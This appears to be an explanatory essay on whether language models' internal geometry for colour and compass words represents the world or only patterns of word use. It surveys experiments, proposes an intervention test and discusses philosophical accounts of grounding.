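The condition on R allows only rotations and reflections, which leave every distance unchanged, so the mapping can work on new objects only if the two spaces already have similar shapes. In the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates for 64% of the remaining objects, and was the nearest for about 5%. Shuffling the words reduced the 64% to below 1%.

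This is strong evidence of shared structure, but only on a coarse scale. Li and colleagues say that 100 neighbouring words correspond roughly to a broad class of meanings. A list that long could hold every common colour word, so the score can't show whether "red" lies nearer to "orange" than to "green". The match was also much weaker for very common words (25%, compared with 64% for rare ones) and for words with several meanings, and "orange" is common and ambiguous.

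The researchers had also supplied thousands of correct pairs, which Bender and Koller's second experiment does not allow. Li and colleagues tried several methods that need no pairs, but all failed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a later, small-scale success. Schnaus and colleagues matched ten kinds of object between image and language models without any pairs, with up to 100% accuracy. Ramidi and Scharp argue that an octopus with a camera could do the same. It would arrange its photographs by similarity, try many ways of matching that arrangement to the islanders' signals, and eventually produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one.

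The method should work better for colours than for compass directions, because a regular ring of eight points fits the compass in sixteen ways. To choose among them, the octopus would need to use words outside the ring. For instance, in text written mostly in the northern hemisphere, "north" probably appears often near "snow" and "cold", so photographs of snow could help identify which point is north.

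Søgaard's reply makes it plausible that text contains enough structure to work out what many words refer to. But most structural theories also require the system itself to use that structure, and in these experiments the researchers find the mapping, while the language model doesn't use it.

### When the match with colour is a by-product

Williams starts from the requirement that a model must exploit a structural match for that match to count as representation. If the embeddings of a model's colour words match CIELAB, the match could be a coincidence, or it could help explain the model's success. It could also be a by-product of two other matches, one between the embeddings and the statistics of colour words, and one between those statistics and the colours. In that case the model might be exploiting only the match with the word statistics, and on a structural theory its embeddings would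 represent facts about words.

To rule out the possibility that the geometry represents only patterns of word use, researchers have to show both that the model's processing responds to the relations among its embeddings and that the match between those relations and the relations among colours explains the model's success.

#### Relations that a model can respond to

For the first part, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on capital cities. When a model produced "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to its hidden state. Adding the same vector during a prompt about China made the model favour "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, the model was responding to a relation that holds between many countries and their capitals. Williams warns that a model sensitive to such offsets may still be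 insensitive to distances in general, so each claimed correspondence needs its own evidence.

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory explains which parts of a model make such relations usable. Some internal codes have no useful structure. For example, a model may number its tokens arbitrarily, in which case it means nothing that the numbers for "red" and "table" are close. Directions in the embedding space and distances between activations can both carry content, but a relation between two activations represents something only if an operation uses it. Attention heads, which control how much one token draws on others, perform such an operation because they compare pairs of activations. Older recurrent networks, which compress everything they have read into one state, have no equivalent.

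A hue circle that researchers find with cosine distance may not be the one that the model's own operations respond to, if they respond to any, because attention heads don't measure cosine distance. For activations x and y, a head's basic comparison has the form xᵀWy, where W is a matrix of learned weights that can magnify differences in hue or ignore them. A head is also limited to comparing tokens in the prompt, so it can compare red with orange and green in "Is red more like orange or green?" but not in "the car is red". In the second case, the model can still compare its final hidden state with the output vectors for every word in its vocabulary when it chooses the next word.

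#### What counts as success

The second part, explaining success, depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and for a few weeks hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland's capital, even though it correctly predicts what people are likely to write.

Following Shea, Williams chooses between these standards by looking at how the model acquired its habits. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and evolution preserved this habit because those things were usually food. A frog therefore succeeds when it catches food and fails when it swallows a flying speck of dirt. Likewise, what counts as success for a language model depends on what its training rewarded.

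Next-word prediction trains a model to produce probable text, even when that text is false. Many developers then train their models further with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that this network scores highly. When people prefer an answer because it is true, its truth is part of the reason the model gives it.

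People can reward only what they believe, which weakens this contrast. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw". They can judge colours better, because they can look at them, but probably few of the answers they rate are about how similar two colours look. Feedback may therefore give a model the general task of telling the truth without changing its colour geometry much.

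A model trained to predict the next word could still represent the world. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. It might start from the true capitals and add suitable errors. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello, is a real example. Yetman reports that it made legal moves 99.98% of the time even when researchers had left a quarter of the possible games out of its training data. When they altered its hidden states to change the colour of a piece, its predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The legal moves depend on the board, so tracking the board helps a model predict the transcript. Ordinary text seldom depends on exactly how similar two colours look, so tracking that similarity would help a model much less.

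Training a model on a task about the world doesn't guarantee that it will represent the world. Andreakis and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 3 to answer compass questions correctly, but it seems to have succeeded largely by matching sentence patterns.

#### Changing one match at a time

Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model relies on the match between its geometry and the world or the match between its geometry and word statistics. Researchers would change the geometry at some layer to fit the world more closely, separately change it to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Weakening the match that the model relies on should also harm performance more than weakening the other. For a model trained only to predict text, performance would mean the probability it gives to suitable text, and for one trained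 with human feedback, it would mean giving true answers.

The experiment needs cases where patterns of word use don't match the facts about the world. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", its capital.

Chen and colleagues came close to this when they shifted GPT-Neo's hidden states for cities towards and away from the cities' true coordinates. Williams criticises them for scoring the model's answers by whether they were true, although GPT-Neo was trained only to predict text, and for not comparing the effect with that of changing how well the hidden states match word statistics.

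### What the experiments have separated

The same comparison is missing from the rest of the literature. In the table, "answers only" means researchers did not examine or change the model's internal states.

| Study | Domain | What it measured | Strength of match | Evidence of use | World and word use separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | Colour words | Hidden states against CIELAB | Weak: tau of 0.26 at BERT's best layer in random sentences | None | No; fastText did almost as well |
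| Loyola and colleagues (2026) | Colour descriptions | Hidden states against CIELAB | Weak: peak CKA of 0.20 to 0.26 in text-only models | No intervention | No |
| Modell and colleagues | Colour names | Order and distances around a loop | Right order, loose distances | None | No |
| Patel and Pavlick | Colours | GPT-3's labels for rotated colour codes | 21% right, against 11% when shuffled | Answers only | No; rotation controlled for memorised pairs |
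| Patel and Pavlick | Directions | GPT-3's labels for rotated grids | 29% right, possibly chance | Answers only | No |
| Marjieh and colleagues | Colour codes | GPT-4's similarity ratings and colour names | Ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 | Answers only | Partly, by comparing Russian and English |
| Kawakita and colleagues | Colour codes | Matching of unlabelled colours | 91% for GPT-4, 12% for GPT-3.5 | Answers only | No |
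| Bhalla and colleagues | Colour codes | Shape of Llama's hidden states | Hue circle, with lightness | Moving the states changed the colour named | No |
| Karkada and colleagues | Months, years, US states | Word vectors and hidden states | Close to the predicted curves | None | Partly, by erasing counts for pairs of months |
| Cohn and Blackwell | Compass directions | Answers about simple scenes | Up to 92% right | Answers only | No |
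| Tehenan and colleagues | "Left", "above" and similar | Angles between opposites | Strong in three dimensions, mixed in the full state | Adding a vector set the answer in 74% of trials | No |
| Berdnikov and Liokumovich | Stars | Hidden states against positions in the sky | Median error of 12° to 21° in six of seven models | None | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Cities | Effect of changing predicted coordinates | A probe could predict coordinates | Pushing away from the truth cut accuracy, but without a random control | No |
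| Wurgaft and colleagues | Weekdays | Curves of hidden states and of answers | The two curves correlated at 0.99 | Moving along the curve changed the answer in order | No |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Months | Effect of patching hidden states | Circle present | The model added numbers instead | No |

GPT-4 divided the blues differently in Russian, and the months still formed a circle after the counts were erased. Both results partly separate word use from the structure of the world, and they point towards word use. Neither experiment tested whether a closer match with the world would have improved the model's performance.

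### A test for colour words

Applying Williams's test to colour would require words whose use in text doesn't match their positions in CIELAB. "Black" and "white" are as far apart as possible in lightness, yet they form a stock phrase, and "red" and "green" may be another such pair. "Brown" and "orange" name colours of about the same hue, but "brown" often describes hair and wood, while "orange" is also the name of a fruit. These examples are plausible guesses, and researchers would first have to count how the words occur, ideally in the model's training text.

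They would then have three tables of distances between the same words: one from the model, one from word use and one from colour. A simple check is possible before anyone changes the model. If the model matches colour only by way of word use, and the relations are roughly linear, the correlations should satisfy

r(model, colour) ≈ r(model, word use) × r(word use, colour).

If the values on the right were, for example, 0.8 and 0.5, the model should correlate with colour at about 0.4. A clearly higher correlation would suggest that the model had learned something about colour that the measure of word use does not capture.

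The intervention could go like this:

1. Find a small set of directions in the hidden states that carries most of the information about colour, and let xᵢ be the position of word i within it.
2. Make one layout of the words from the colour distances and another from the word-use distances. Rotate and scale each to fit the model's existing layout as well as possible. Call the new positions of word i cᵢ and tᵢ.
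3. While the model runs, move each word part of the way towards cᵢ in one condition and towards tᵢ in the other, keeping the average size of the move the same. Add a third condition with random moves of that size.
4. Measure the probability the model gives to the real next words in new passages about colour. If it has had human feedback, also ask questions with answers that people can check by looking, such as whether brown paint is more like orange paint or grey paint.

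If moving towards cᵢ improved the model's performance more than moving towards tᵢ, that would be evidence that the geometry represents colour. The opposite result would be evidence that it represents patterns of word use. If performance changed little in either condition, the model may not use these distances, or its performance may already have been near its best.

The colour distances should come from people comparing coloured samples, because judgements about colour names may reflect language instead of sight, as they did for colour-blind people.

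"Word use" has no natural limit. The simplest way to measure it is to count pairs of words, but text also contains sentences explaining that brown is a dark orange, and a model that predicts text well should learn from those too. If the colours themselves predicted a model's geometry better than pair counts did, that would show that the model uses more than pair counts, but a richer description of the text might still predict the geometry as well as colour does. Researchers could test increasingly rich descriptions, such as word vectors and the predictions of a small language model. If word use came to include everything that text implies about how colours look, there would be little difference between representing word use and representing the colours.

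Compass directions may be a better starting point than colours, because stock phrases such as "north and south" probably widen the gap between the geometry that word use would predict and the actual layout of the directions. If moving the embedding of "north" away from that of "south" made a model better at questions about turning, the tendency of the two words to appear together would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

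### Whether indirect contact is enough

Some philosophers doubt that we must choose between the world and word use when we explain the geometry, since the world helps to cause the patterns in text. People see colours and describe them, and the model learns from the written descriptions.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept this in *The Vector Grounding Problem* but argue that matching structure alone cannot ground meaning. They separate five things that researchers call grounding: a link from a representation to the world, to the senses and movement, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a database. Only the first connects a representation to something other than more representations. They argue that this link requires a causal connection with the thing represented and a history that gives the system's internal states a function, so that those states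 can be wrong. In the Christmas example, such a function would make the position of "red" a mistake.

The causal connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned the word from others, whose own knowledge traces back to uranium. On this view, language models add one more link to the chain. Williams sees a serious difficulty in that people constantly use words for things that are absent, imaginary or in the past, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But this is also true of what people learn from one another. Someone blind from birth who says that rubies are red is surely talking about red, even if none of the conversations behind that belief took place near a ruby. The comparison is better support for the claim that models can refer to things indirectly than for the claim that their embeddings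 have any particular geometry.

Mollo and Millière look mainly to human feedback for the function, as Williams does. They suggest more tentatively that examples in a prompt could supply a temporary function, illustrating this with Patel and Pavlick's colour task. But in that task's rotated worlds, the right answer was whatever fitted the prompt, even when it was false of the actual colour. GPT-3 did about equally well in those worlds, so its success is weak evidence that the standard for a right answer was colour itself.

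Ramidi and Scharp propose that a model's words get their meanings from having the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way by patterns in human experience. This explains why embeddings of text, images and brain activity often have similar structure, but it does not easily explain how an embedding could be wrong. If an embedding put "red" beside "green" because the words often appear together in writing about Christmas, that placement would still have a good cause in human experience. To count it as a mistake about colour, the account would need something more, perhaps a function that the embedding is supposed to serve.

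They also show why a shared structure needn't mean contact with the thing described. "Dragon" in English and *dragão* in Portuguese have similar neighbours, including words for snakes and monsters, although dragons don't exist. They therefore reject the stronger reading of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that the shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. They also don't claim that the shared structure is universal, since it might come from the methods used to make embeddings, from how human brains organise information, or from conditions on Earth.

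For colour, the second possibility is almost certainly part of the answer. People build cameras around human vision, and the hue circle itself comes from the eye and brain. An image model and a language model may therefore agree on it only because both reflect human sight. They could still represent colour as people see it, but "the world" would then include the people looking at it. Compass directions depend less on human senses, although people chose to divide the compass into eight.

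#### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman sets out conditions that could be met whichever side is right. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if:

- R carries information about z, which means that knowing z reduces uncertainty about R. In symbols, H(R) − H(R | z) is greater than zero, where H measures uncertainty.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, so that small changes in the circumstances don't upset it.
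- R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

He proposes that these conditions are together sufficient for representation, and leaves open whether all of them are necessary. They rule out many correlations that go unused. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about what ink the print shop had, but a driver doesn't use that information when reading the map.

The conditions don't rule out that the geometry represents only word use, because z can be a feature of the text as easily as a feature of the world. A hidden state for "turquoise" may carry information about both a hue and the words that tend to appear near "turquoise", and disturbing that state could affect both the colour the model names and the words it predicts. Yetman says he is neutral about whether models represent only text. Even if his argument shows that models do more than look up stored answers,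 it doesn't decide between Williams's two explanations.

He does offer a reason to take indirect information seriously. Cells in the visual cortex respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their activity as information about objects. Similarly, a model might represent colours by way of patterns of word use, rather than representing the patterns themselves. The comparison is limited because an animal has to deal with the objects themselves, and light on the retina helps it to do so, whereas a model trained only on prediction can succeed by representing only how words are used.

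### Models that also learn from images

Images can link a colour loop to something outside text. If a photograph of a red door produces an internal state close to the one for the word "red", that state depends on the door's recorded colour as well as on how people use the word. A few such links could determine which colours some parts of the loop represent, and on moderate structuralism the remaining relations could then help determine what the other parts represent. The loop's shape need not change, so the same geometry could represent colours in one model and patterns of word use in another.

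Mollo and Millière think images are neither necessary nor enough for a model to represent the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. It would connect words richly with sensations, but like a language model it would learn only from records people had left. They think CLIP, which learned to give photographs and their captions similar embeddings, also falls short, because they see nothing in its training that would give it the function of describing the world correctly.

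That verdict seems too strict for colour. CLIP's training penalises it for matching a photograph of a red door with a caption for a blue one, and the penalty depends on the colours in the photograph. This is at least close to a standard of accuracy, even if nobody checks whether the captions are true. Mollo and Millière allow that models such as GPT-4, which process images as well as text, could meet their conditions on tasks where success depends on the world.

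Images make it easier to separate colour from word use, since a researcher can change one and keep the other. In a picture of the word "green" in red ink, for example, the word and the colour conflict. Images would help much less with compass direction. An ordinary photograph doesn't show which way the camera was pointing, and most maps put north at the top, so a model that learned "north" from maps might connect it with the top of the page rather than a direction on the ground.
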